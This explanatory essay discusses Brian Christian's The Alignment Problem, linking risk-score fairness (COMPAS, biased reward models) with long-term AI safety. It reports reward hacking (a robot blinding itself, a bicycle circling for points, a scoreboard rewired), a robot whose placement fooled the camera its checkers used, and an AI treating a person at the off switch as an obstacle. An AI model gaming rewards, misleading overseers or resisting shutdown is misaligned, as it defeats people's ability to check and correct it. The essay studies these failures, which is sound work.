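# How Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem connects machine-learning fairness with long-term AI safety

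## What did Christian set out to do with The Alignment Problem?

In *The Alignment Problem: Machine Learning and Human Values* (2020), the American author Brian Christian describes for general readers the effort to make machine-learning systems do what people want. The nonfiction book covers both the unfair decisions that algorithms already make about people and the dangers that much more capable AI could bring later, subjects that its best-known predecessors had taken up separately. Christian claims that both belong to one research project. He put "four years of research" into the book, as he told Polhemus (2020) in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*, and drew heavily on interviews with researchers in the field.

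Christian has a degree in computer science and philosophy from Brown University and a master's in poetry from the University of Washington, according to *Brian Christian*, a profile for Oxford's alumni pages (Wood, 2024). His first book, *The Most Human Human* (2011), is about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), which he wrote with the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, applies methods from computer science to everyday decisions.

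Christian gave his longest account of why he wrote *The Alignment Problem*, his third book, in *#92*, a podcast episode from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). He told the host, Robert Wiblin, that he had spent his whole career on the question of what computing teaches us about what it means to be human. His first book approached it through communication, the second through decision making, and *The Alignment Problem* through values. He called it "almost a religious question of a kind" and added that it had lately become urgent as well.

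Christian is also closer to the field he covers than most science writers are. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Brian Christian* lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research group at Berkeley, among his affiliations. By 2024 he was also a doctoral candidate at Oxford, working on AI systems better aligned with people. His account of the research is best read as that of a sympathetic insider.

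### Four terms

In machine learning, engineers fit a program's behaviour to data or feedback instead of writing it out rule by rule. For example, a program that recognises dogs in a phone's photo album learns from many labelled pictures rather than from a written description of a dog. It adjusts until its guesses match the labels.

The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system do what people actually want, not just what they specified or measured. Christian gave Wiblin the everyday example of phone notifications. Social media companies used to predict how likely a user was to tap on each notification, and sent the ones with the highest chance. Taps were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the companies presumably wanted, which was for users to stay. The proxy failed, and people burned out, switched notifications off or left the platform.

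Fairness research studies bias, accountability and transparency in automated decisions about people. An ordinary example, given on Brian Christian's website under *The Alignment Problem*, is software that sifts job applicants' résumés for years before anyone discovers its gender bias.

Long-term AI safety is work to prevent severe harm, including loss of human control, from AI systems much more capable than today's. The most extreme concern is existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Christian illustrates the problem with a basketball scoreboard. A reasonably intelligent agent rewarded for a high score will learn to play basketball. A superintelligent one would learn that the score is only electrical current running through the board, and would rewire the board to show 9,999. Anyone who then tried to restore the true score would be interfering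 with the system's reward.

Definitions of the alignment problem vary across Christian's appearances, which matters for a book meant to connect fairness with safety. The show notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 098 Brian Christian* (2021) describe the problem as how to build AI that does what "we" want. The abstract of a talk he gave that May, the University of Vermont's *The Alignment Problem* (2021), defines it as whether a system's objectives capture "their human designers' intent". A parole tool could match its designers' intent and still be unfair to the defendants it scores, so the narrower definition leaves out part of what fairness researchers study. The broader one can include those defendants, but it does not specify who "we" are.

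Christian came close to this difficulty himself when he discussed GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He said that theoretical papers on alignment tend to be about whether a robot called R will faithfully do what H, the human who built it, has in mind. But users of GPT-3 did not build the model, they cannot retrain it at will, and OpenAI can cut off their access. The notifications story raises a similar problem. Facebook now uses reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible), so a user who turns notifications off six messages from now counts as a loss today. This fixes the company's problem, but it is less clear whether it serves the user. Christian pointed out that DeepMind, the AI laboratory, had used the same method to master Atari video games, and said of Facebook's users, "We are the Atari game in that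 situation."

### The situation in 2016

Christian began working on the book full-time between the summer and autumn of 2016. Two existing books framed the subject for him.

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than humans. Bostrom argued that such a machine could be very hard to control, and that even a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, could end in catastrophe if the machine pursued it without limit. *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, is about software already in use. O'Neil examined the systems that employers, lenders, schools and police forces use to score people, and objected to those that are secret, widely used and harmful to the people they misjudge. Christian describes Bostrom as having pulled the fire alarm over long-term existential risk,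 and O'Neil as having done the same among people who study the ethics of machine learning.

In 2016, Christian thought he saw the communities working on long-term AI safety and present-day data ethics "really colliding", by which he meant that their questions were becoming part of a shared research agenda. Situations that had been thought experiments in 2013 or 2014 were turning up in working systems, and a technical research programme on AI safety had started. Two publications from the summer of 2016 marked the moment for him: the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that courts use to predict reoffending, and the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

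Christian also saw attitudes toward AI safety change while he was writing the book. At the 2016 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, people who said they worked on safety got puzzled looks. A year later, the conference held a day-long workshop on safety, and by his account working on it had become normal.

This is decent evidence that safety research was gaining standing among machine-learning researchers. It is weaker evidence that safety and fairness research were converging, since a field can grow quickly without moving closer to another. Christian openly said that the link between the two began as his own hunch. When he tried it out on people early in his research, about half agreed and half disagreed, and he remembered the idea as "pretty polarising". He was betting on where the field would go rather than reporting a consensus, and he chose his material accordingly.

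### A book about the response

Wiblin asked Christian what gap in the market he had been trying to fill. His answer had two parts, one about the story and one about teaching.

Others had already raised the alarm about AI, so Christian wanted to write about what researchers were doing in response. Using the image of a fire alarm, he summed up his subject as "what comes after we've broken the glass and pulled the red handle". His website similarly calls the researchers "first-responders", and the Vermont abstract describes their work as "something of a movement".

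Bostrom and O'Neil each had to persuade readers that a danger existed. Christian's choice let him take much of that as given and spend his pages on experiments, methods and the people behind them. Readers who doubt that advanced AI poses any special danger may therefore find less argument addressing that doubt than in *Superintelligence*.

Writing about solutions did not reassure Christian, who told Wiblin that he had alternated between hope and despair. The first generation of doctoral students in AI safety gave him hope, but the rapid succession of new systems worried him. When he first saw the output of GPT-2, the 2019 predecessor of GPT-3, he felt exhilaration and also "dread in the pit of my stomach", and wondered how anonymous discussion on the internet would survive it. By March 2021 he was "more hopeful than not", though he accepted Wiblin's description of the outlook as touch and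 go.

Christian's second reason for writing the book was that people were talking a great deal about AI without explaining how it worked. He wanted to "sharpen the discourse", so he included what he called a curriculum, a crash course in machine learning. He thinks of himself as an ambassador for computer science to the general public. The interview offers some evidence of an audience for such a course. Wiblin had by then interviewed many people about AI, but admitted that he still sometimes could not picture how machine learning works.

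Christian's reply to him gives a fair idea of the method. He started with Walter Pitts, a homeless teenager in Chicago with a gift for logic, and Warren McCulloch, a neurologist in his forties who became a kind of foster father to Pitts. In the early 1940s they wrote the paper that introduced the artificial neural network. Scientists already knew that a nerve cell takes in many electrical signals and fires only when their combined strength passes a threshold. Pitts and McCulloch turned this into arithmetic. Each artificial neuron adds up the numbers it receives and passes a signal on only if the total exceeds its threshold.

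Later designs replaced the all-or-nothing signal with a graded one, but the output still could not be simply proportional to the input, because stacking proportional layers gains nothing. If one layer doubles a number and the next triples it, together they multiply it by six, which a single layer could do. With thresholds or bends in the response, each added layer lets the network represent something more complicated.

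Christian then described training. In supervised learning, the network sees one example at a time, such as a picture of a truck, and gives an answer. A procedure called backpropagation, an application of the chain rule from calculus, works out how much each connection in the network contributed to the error. The training program then adjusts each connection slightly in the direction that would have improved the answer. After enough examples, the network can handle pictures it has never seen. The principle has stayed much the same, but networks have become far larger. Christian recalled that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, had roughly 60 million connections. GPT-3 had about 175 billion, close to 3,000 times as many.

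Reinforcement learning is harder, and he gave two reasons. The system's own choices affect what it meets next, as a left turn in a maze determines which corridor comes after it. The reward may also arrive only at the end of a long series of steps, so the system has to work out which steps led to it. One solution is temporal difference learning, in which the system learns from changes in its own forecasts. Suppose that on Monday you put the chance of rain on Friday at 80 per cent, and on Tuesday you put it at 60. Tuesday's estimate is probably better, so even before Friday you have evidence that Monday's was too high.

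This technical material bears directly on the question behind all three books. In the 1970s and 1980s neuroscientists began recording individual nerve cells as they fired, and the cells that release dopamine puzzled them. These cells fired strongly when a monkey unexpectedly found a piece of fruit. The burst faded as the monkey kept finding fruit, even though it still wanted to eat, so the cells could not simply be registering reward. Surprise alone did not fit the data either. Peter Dayan, who had worked on the early mathematics of reinforcement learning, and his colleagues at the Salk Institute recognised the pattern as temporal difference learning, in which the cells signalled that things had turned out better than predicted. Christian said that this remains the accepted account, though the biology has many complicated details. For him it showed that researchers were uncovering "some of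 the fundamental learning mechanisms that evolution found", as well as solving engineering problems.

### The record of his own explanations

Christian often talked about the book. Around its release he spoke to Noah Kravitz of the AI Podcast. His Many Minds interview, *Aligning AI with our values* (2021), came out on 17 February, a day before his *Brain Inspired* episode and about two weeks before his interview with Wiblin. He also discussed failures of alignment and the lessons of a near missile strike in All Turtles' *When AI is misaligned*, and returned to the subject on New Zealand radio in RNZ's *The Alignment Problem* (2023). No interview with Lucas Perry, who hosted podcasts for the Future of Life Institute, has been found, so this account of Christian's aims relies on his other interviews, especially the one with Wiblin.

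All these conversations took place after Christian had finished the book, so his description of 2016 is a recollection. He gave the fullest version when he believed events had supported his view of the two agendas. He told Wiblin that this view had "aged well" and that more people had come to share it than had moved away from it.

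## Are biased algorithms and uncontrolled AI the same technical problem?

Christian argues that the simplest decision software and the largest AI models present the same problem, which is how to get a machine-learning system to do what people want. He told Wiblin that this problem applies both to the "six-parameter linear classifiers" that recommend who should get parole and to language models with 100 billion parameters. A parameter is a number that training adjusts. A linear classifier multiplies each fact about a person by one such number, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. A judge could check that calculation by hand, which nobody can do for a large language model.

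Six is a realistic number of inputs for a risk score. Equivant (formerly Northpointe), the company behind COMPAS, gives that number for its own risk score in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It was responding to a 2018 article that had counted 137 inputs. It said most of those measure defendants' needs and aren't used in the risk score.

Christian interviewed about 100 people for the book, and those he tried the idea on were split about evenly. Wiblin and Harris record that when Wiblin asked whose overall view he felt closest to, Christian named Dario Amodei, a researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had told him early on that the two sets of problems were "really intimately related", even at a technical level. Christian also shared Amodei's expectation that advanced AI would grow out of familiar machine-learning methods. Much of the thesis depends on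 that expectation, because lessons from today's systems apply to later ones only if the later ones resemble them.

### What Concrete Problems contributed

Christian also credited Amodei with showing that abstract worries about AI could become "shovel-ready" work for machine-learning researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and sorts them by where the design goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it impractical to check often. Even with the right objective, the system may behave badly because its training data were poor or because it took a dangerous action while learning.

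"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. This is reward hacking, in which a system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. It should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask a person about every object. While experimenting with ways to clean, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Cleaning materials that worked well on a factory floor could also do a lot of harm in an office.

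None of these failures requires superintelligence. Amodei and his co-authors thought that extreme scenarios made the discussion needlessly speculative, and expected practical research to help with both short-term and long-term risks. This is good support for the half of Christian's thesis that ties long-term safety to ordinary engineering.

The paper gives less support to the other half. It treats accidents as "another class of problem", separate from privacy, security and fairness, and gives fairness one line in a list of related topics near the end. It does predict a "fruitful intersection" between those topics and its own, but it was mostly Christian who went further and presented them as a shared project.

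### Arrests and bicycles

The case for taking that step is easiest to judge with two examples side by side.

Suppose a court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody has a record of all crimes, so the developer of a risk score uses arrests as a proxy. The developer fits the score to past cases, so defendants who resemble people who were rearrested get higher numbers. Now suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but police patrol one twice as heavily. Police will arrest more of its offenders, and the score will rate its residents as more dangerous. The score will appear to work when the developer checks it against new arrests, because those arrests come from the same uneven patrols.

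The bicycle comes from a story Christian told Wiblin. In the 1990s, Danish researchers used reinforcement learning to train a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. They realised that awarding 100 points only on arrival would teach it nothing, since it would first have to get there by luck. So they added points for progress towards the goal and left the program to train over a long weekend. When they came back, it was riding in circles as fast as it could.

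An example with invented numbers shows why. If the program gained a point for each metre it moved closer and lost nothing for moving away, it could earn ten points a lap by riding ten metres closer and ten metres back, and it could repeat this forever. If it also lost a point for each metre it moved away, each lap would earn zero points overall, and only net progress would raise its score. Christian agreed with Wiblin that this asymmetry was the immediate fault, but he compared patching rewards in general to a game of whack-a-mole.

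In both examples, the designers trained the system on a measurable substitute for what they cared about. Better training would not have helped, because a more accurate score would reproduce the pattern of patrols more faithfully, and a more skilful cyclist would circle faster.

The two cases also differ in important ways. The bicycle program found a behaviour that nobody had shown it, whereas the risk score passes on a distortion already in the records. Anyone who watched the bicycle for a minute could see that something was wrong, but the fault in the score is hard to see even for people looking for it, because they have no independent count of crimes. Everyone also agreed on where the bicycle should go, but people disagree about how a court should treat defendants, as the argument over COMPAS soon showed.

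### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to criminal records. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as higher risk. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so its test of the score relied on the same proxy.

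Among defendants who did not reoffend by this definition, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had given low scores to 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants. Black defendants were also 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and gender, with similar criminal histories and the same later record.

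Northpointe replied that its test was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica's own figures largely support the claim of equal predictiveness. Of the defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. In its answer to the company, ProPublica put both rates at about 60 per cent and objected that the mistakes in the other 40 per cent fell unequally on the two groups. The two sides largely agreed on the numbers but disagreed about which ones measure fairness.

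The exact rates need some caution because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important error in the files ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. An invented example shows that the underlying conflict does not depend on the exact rates. Two groups of 1,000 people have reoffending rates of 50 and 30 per cent. In each group, the score flags 60 per cent of reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend.

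| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Everyone who does not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

The score treats the groups identically by two reasonable standards. But among people who would never reoffend, it is more than twice as likely to flag those in group A as those in group B.

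This happens because equal precision means that the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is the same in both groups. If 60 per cent of flags are correct, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Group A has more reoffenders, so at the same detection rate it gets more correct flags and therefore more wrong ones. Those wrong flags also fall on fewer people, since 500 members of group A do not reoffend, compared with 700 in group B.

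Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the relationship in one equation. With p for the share of a group that reoffends:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate

The last two factors are the same for both groups in the example, and their product is 0.4. The first factor is 1 for group A and 3/7 for group B, which gives false positive rates of 40 and 17 per cent. To raise group B's rate to 40 per cent while still flagging 180 reoffenders, a court would have to flag 280 people who would not reoffend, and precision in that group would drop to 39 per cent.

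In the Broward County data, the reoffending rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Chouldechova concluded that a score equally precise for both groups must then have unequal false positive rates or unequal false negative rates. But the equation does not require a gap in false positive rates as wide as 45 to 23 per cent. COMPAS flagged 72 per cent of black reoffenders and only 52 per cent of white ones. If it had flagged 72 per cent of both, with precision unchanged, the white false positive rate would have been about 32 per cent.

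### Whose values count

The COMPAS dispute can serve as evidence for Christian's thesis because it involved a specification problem. People wanted a fair score, but "fair" had several meanings, and it took mathematics to show that no formula could satisfy them all.

It also leads to the most serious objection to the thesis. Even when everyone understands the equation, someone still has to choose, and machine learning doesn't determine the choice. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Much depends on what a court does with the score. If a flag adds twelve months to a sentence, people who would never reoffend serve an average of 4.8 extra months in group A and about 2.1 in group B. If a flag brings help instead, as with a federal tool that Chouldechova mentions, the same gap means something quite different. A critic might also object that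 no court should sentence people on a forecast, however accurate, and better engineering cannot answer that objection.

Like the narrower definition of alignment in Christian's Vermont talk, the definition of an accident in *Concrete Problems* starts from the designer's intent, so it leaves out objections from the people a system scores. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examines this kind of gap by matching three of the original problems to real deployments and looking for aspects of each problem that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

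Christian told Wiblin that he saw the world's largest problems as essentially alignment problems, in which societies pursue imperfect measures such as GDP. Wiblin replied that climate change persists even though people have long known that profit and the public interest diverge. Some groups gain from the situation, he said, and the rest lose the political fight or fail to coordinate. Christian called this "totally fair" and said that advanced AI would probably face the same dynamics.

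He had also planned a tenth chapter on people who want different things, but the book was already about 18 months overdue. It would have covered social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-20th century that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Christian had noticed Bostrom reading a textbook on the subject in 2016 or 2017, which suggests that conflicts over values concern long-term safety researchers too. A superintelligent system that faithfully served one company or government would leave out everyone else's interests.

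This reply shows that fairness and safety share the question of whose values count, but this also means that a large part of what they share is political. The word "technical" in the thesis then applies only to the work that begins once people have settled what they want, or at least who decides.

### Risk scores and agents

A different objection, from the long-term safety side, is that losing control of an AI system requires a capable agent that pursues goals. A formula with six inputs does not pursue goals, plan or resist correction, and a court that dislikes it can stop using it.

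*Concrete Problems* partly supports this objection. Amodei and colleagues wrote that some of their problems make sense only in reinforcement learning, and that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward dangerously. They also thought that systems that only give people recommendations usually have limited potential for harm, whereas a system in direct control of an industrial process could do damage that people cannot correct. COMPAS gives recommendations, but few fairness researchers would accept that its potential for harm is therefore small, so the two fields differ even on which present systems deserve the most worry.

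The same authors describe autonomy, complexity and reinforcement learning as "amplifiers" of safety problems that can exist without them. This is Christian's best reply. On this view, the bad proxy is the common fault, and capability determines how much damage it does and how hard that damage is to undo. He gave Wiblin an example from OpenAI that lies between the two extremes. Researchers wanted a robot to move an object to a certain point, and it moved the object to a place that only looked right from the camera's angle. Christian considered this "good old fashioned misalignment" rather than deceit, because the training had never distinguished being in the right place from appearing to be there. Still, the robot's own actions misled the people who were supposed to check its work, and no risk score misleads people in that way.

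The strength of the reply depends on whether dangerous AI develops gradually from present systems. Christian expected it to. He told Wiblin in 2021 that he did not share the view, common at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that capabilities might jump suddenly and that current approaches could not be made safe as systems became more powerful. But he was relieved that people there were working on that possibility and thought they should have more resources. If they are right, we may learn little about how to control a much more capable agent from fixing bad proxies in today's software.

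Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) make a more cautious argument for bringing the two concerns together in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They object to dividing AI ethics into near-term and long-term research because the labels are ambiguous and run together four separate dimensions on which priorities can differ. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, the division makes it harder for each group to notice relevant work by the other. The summary includes lasting effects on race relations and power among long-term issues. By that standard, a simple risk score used in thousands of cases could be a long-term concern.

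Prunkl and Whittlestone accepted that the two groups have different priorities and did not claim that they have the same problem. They wanted researchers to describe the differences more precisely, which would justify collaboration even if Christian were wrong about the technical connection.

### Christian's research on reward models

Christian has since tested part of the thesis himself. Developers often train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its scores guide the language model's training. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, much as arrests are a proxy for crime.

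In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten publicly available reward models built on two families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every possible one-token answer. A token is a word or fragment of text. Gemma's vocabulary contains about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000.

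Two models from the same developer gave different answers. One ranked variants of "love" near the top, while the other scored "freedom" higher. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. In one model, "homosexuals" ranked almost last, among fragments of computer code. The researchers think this is probably because such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. Training meant to make the models harmless may therefore have taught them to give low scores to the groups themselves.

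To compare the models with people, the team used a website where more than 12,000 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the average agreement between models and people was 0.29. Leaving ties aside, models and people put about 65 of every 100 pairs in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. The models agreed more with one another, at 0.55. People ranked "Black people" about 200th among more than 7,000 items, while the models' average ranking was about 6,600th.

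This is the best evidence so far for the thesis, because a single measurement shows both kinds of failure. The reward model's scores differ from people's preferences, which is an alignment problem, and the differences devalue particular groups, which is a fairness problem. Christian and colleagues presented the work at a leading fairness conference. But the website's visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and could ask for context. The team also did not establish how much these biases carry over to the language models people use. Because the experiment concerns a flawed proxy, it does not answer the objection about capable agents.

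To find the source of the differences, a second study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), put 54 versions of the question to the same ten models, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. It used word lists that psychologists had sorted into agency (individual achievement) and communion (relationships). When the question was positive, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and models built on Gemma favoured communion words. The top ten answers from the Gemma group included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama group.

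The same pattern already appeared in the underlying language models, before anyone had trained them to predict preferences. The team compared the probabilities that different language models assigned to each answer. The difference between the logarithms of two models' probabilities works like a hidden reward that would turn the first model into the second. The researchers weighted this difference by the average of the two probabilities to keep junk answers that neither model would give from distorting the result. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons from Gemma to Llama, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

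The team then trained its own reward models on both families, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. That was not enough in an exploratory test with a third family, Qwen, and another group's reward models, trained with a different method, still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. A developer can therefore collect people's preferences carefully and still train a system towards values that came from the base model and that none of those people chose.

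## How does the book lead a general reader from present harms to long-term risk?

Christian begins with harms that readers may know from the news, teaches machine learning as he goes, and leaves most of the long-term problems for the last third of the book. He told Wiblin and Harris that the first third, which covers biased hiring tools and medical errors, is an "on-ramp" for people who have never thought seriously about the safety of self-driving cars, let alone of AI as capable as a person. He also called it an "intuition pump", a philosophers' term for an example meant to prompt a judgement that the reader can apply elsewhere. Someone who has seen how a badly trained program can put a person in jail should find it easier to imagine a worse version in the near future.

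### Three parts

The first part, Prophecy, is about systems that predict and classify. It covers COMPAS and facial recognition that fails on minorities, but the example that best prepares the reader for the later argument is a medical one, which Rohin Shah (2020) describes in his summary of the book. Rich Caruana had trained a neural network on data about pneumonia patients, while a colleague was building a simpler model whose rules people could read. One rule said that patients with asthma were at low risk and could be treated at home. Doctors explained that the pattern was probably real, because hospitals often put these patients straight into intensive care, and so fewer of them died. A hospital that followed the rule would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk. Caruana realised that his neural network must have learned the same pattern, but in a form nobody could read.

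The model predicted well and would have become dangerous only if someone had acted on its predictions. This prepares the reader for the book's second part, Agency, which is about systems that act to gain reward and whose choices affect what happens to them next.

Christian describes a simulated world that David Ackley and Michael Littman built in the early 1990s. Each creature inherited a reward function, which set how much it liked food or disliked predators, and spent its life learning to collect as much reward as it could. Its offspring inherited the function with random changes. A liking for trees spread because trees hid the creatures from predators. But older creatures learned to stay near trees so well that they never left them, and they starved. Ackley called this "tree senility". Evolution never removed it, because it set in after the creatures had reproduced.

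A creature died because its skill grew while its reward function stayed the same. This is probably the most important idea in Agency for a reader trying to understand long-term risk, since it shows how a goal that works well enough for a weak system can become harmful in a stronger one.

By the end of Agency, the reader has also seen that designers are bad at writing rewards by hand, as with the bicycle that rode in circles to collect points. The third part, Normativity, therefore turns to systems that learn what people want. Its three chapters cover copying people, inferring their goals from their behaviour, and remaining uncertain about those goals.

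Each approach has its own problems. A car that copies a human driver may drift slightly out of position. It has no examples to follow there, because the human never made that mistake, so its next error is likely to be larger. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell solved this by switching control back and forth at random between the driver and the program during training, so that the program's examples also included how a person recovers.

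The topic of machines copying people also brings the reader back to fairness. Christian pointed out that a company trying to hire a more diverse group of engineers should not train a résumé filter on its hiring decisions from the 1990s, because the filter will repeat them.

The closest link between the two subjects is a 2018 accident in which a self-driving Uber hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road. The software kept switching between classifying her as a cyclist and as a pedestrian, and each time it worked out her likely path from scratch. As far as Christian knew, its training data contained no jaywalkers. He compared this to image software that fails on black people because its training data include too few of them. The comparison is good, but missing data was only part of the cause. Uber had also cut the safety staff in each car from two to one and overridden the car's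 built-in automatic braking.

### Where existential risk comes in

None of the nine chapters is devoted to existential risk, and Christian introduces it gradually. In a sentence from the introduction quoted by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, he gives two causes for alarm: research is getting closer to "general" intelligence, and existing systems are reaching into ethically difficult parts of people's lives.

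Christian returns to the subject in Agency, where he asks what a superintelligent machine would do if it were rewarded for learning. Such a machine would have little reason to feed itself false data, because that would cut it off from new information. But Christian told Wiblin that it might still take the solar system apart to build a telescope.

In Normativity, control becomes a practical design problem. A system that is certain its reward function is correct has no reason to treat a person reaching for the off switch differently from any other obstacle. If its designers make it uncertain about the reward, the person's action becomes evidence that it has misunderstood what people want, which gives it a reason to let itself be switched off. This uncertainty does not settle when the system should obey. For example, if a driver reaching for a drink accidentally knocks the autopilot switch,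 the car should probably keep steering.

Normativity also deals with uncertainty about morality itself. In an exchange collected in Goodreads' *The Alignment Problem Quotes*, Christian suggests that it might be well worth spending a million years to get our values right. His interviewee agrees, and says that "having the wrong moral view" can be thought of as an existential risk. This is far removed from the book's earlier discussion of résumé filters, but the worry is still that a system will pursue the wrong thing.

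### Explaining through stories

The prologue introduces neural networks through Walter Pitts. In 1935, aged 12, he hid from bullies in a Detroit library and spent three days reading a difficult book on logic. He wrote to Bertrand Russell, who had co-written it, to point out mistakes, and Russell invited him to study at Cambridge. Pitts was too young to go, but three years later he ran away to hear Russell lecture in Chicago. There he met a student, Jerry Lettvin, who later introduced him to Warren McCulloch.

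The story also contains the first technical lesson. If one of their artificial neurons has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a threshold of 0.5, it fires when either input is 1, which is the logical "or". With a threshold of 1.5, it fires only when both are 1, which is "and". Pitts knew logic and McCulloch knew nerve cells, so the reader learns the idea by following how they came to work together.

Christian can also explain a method without equations. He takes the name of the usual training procedure, "stochastic gradient descent", apart word by word: a random example, a direction, a small step. For temporal difference learning he relies on weather forecasts, chess and the dopamine puzzle. A textbook would give a formula, which in simplified form is:

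prediction error = reward received + new forecast − old forecast

When a monkey finds fruit worth 1 that it did not expect, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and its dopamine cells fire strongly. Once it fully expects the fruit, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and this response disappears. A chess player whose chances of winning fall from 60 to 30 per cent after an opponent's reply has an error of −0.3, and can learn from it before the game ends. Readers can follow all three cases without the formula. The dopamine example also gives them a reason to care about reinforcement learning, because the same process happens in their own brains.

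Christian also follows a failure through several attempted repairs. In 2015 DeepMind announced a program that could learn roughly 60 Atari games, most of them to a superhuman level, but it scored zero at *Montezuma's Revenge*. A player of that game has to climb ladders, cross a chasm and dodge an enemy before earning any points, so a program that starts by acting at random gets no signal that it is on the right track. Researchers knew that babies prefer to look at things they have not seen before, so they gave the program extra reward for unfamiliar images. It could then play most of the game.

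But when another group put a television in a maze, a novelty-seeking program stopped in front of it and flicked through the channels indefinitely. A team at Berkeley tried to fix this by making a network guess which action had been taken between two frames of a game, so that it would focus on what a player can control. Christian told Wiblin that he did not think researchers had "a unified story yet". The sequence gives readers a realistic idea of research, in which solving one problem often exposes another.

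Christian, who calls himself an ambassador for computer science, was surprised that computer scientists were among his most enthusiastic readers. He later told Hamilton (2024), in *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian*, that he also hoped the book could serve as "a kind of machine-learning 101" for people in other professions, such as judges who suddenly have to use risk scores after decades on the bench.

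### One chapter from start to finish

The chapter "Inference" shows how these methods work together. It opens with the psychologist Felix Warneken carrying a stack of magazines to a closed cabinet, bumping into the doors and backing away, apparently puzzled. A toddler walks over and opens them for him. In 2006 Warneken and Michael Tomasello showed that 18-month-old children work out what an adult is trying to do and help without being asked.

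The technical idea is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the reward it seems to be aimed at. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Inferring a goal can be easier than copying behaviour, because goals are often simpler than actions. A driver's aims fit in a sentence or two, but nobody could list every traffic situation. Researchers at Stanford used the method to teach a model helicopter stunts. The system could work out what the human pilot was attempting, even from failed attempts, and then do it better.

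In 2017 researchers extended the idea to things that people cannot demonstrate. Few people can do a backflip or describe the joint forces involved, but anyone can recognise one. The researchers showed a person two clips of a simulated robot, which at first moved randomly, and asked which looked more like a backflip. The program used each answer to revise its estimate of the reward, then practised and offered two more clips. After an hour and about 900 choices, the robot could land backflips. Each choice supplies at most one bit of information, so the person conveyed the idea of a backflip in no more than 113 bytes, roughly the size of a short text message.

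The open problem is that people don't always want what their behaviour suggests. Christian knows someone with an alcohol addiction whose apps had detected that pictures of alcohol held the person's attention. An algorithm that infers goals from attention will infer that this person wants to see more of them. In the book, Christian calls such systems "digital butlers" that watch us closely without understanding "who we hope to become". He told Wiblin that we lack good formal models of second-order desires, or desires about what to desire.

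Christian suggests regulation that would let people see and correct a company's model of their preferences. The blogger Bayesian Investor objects that this would force Facebook to simplify its system, and doubts that an interface built for everyone would help an addict much. The objection has some merit, but it concerns only the remedy, and the book has already made the problem clear through the examples of the toddler, the helicopter and the backflip.

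### What the restraint costs

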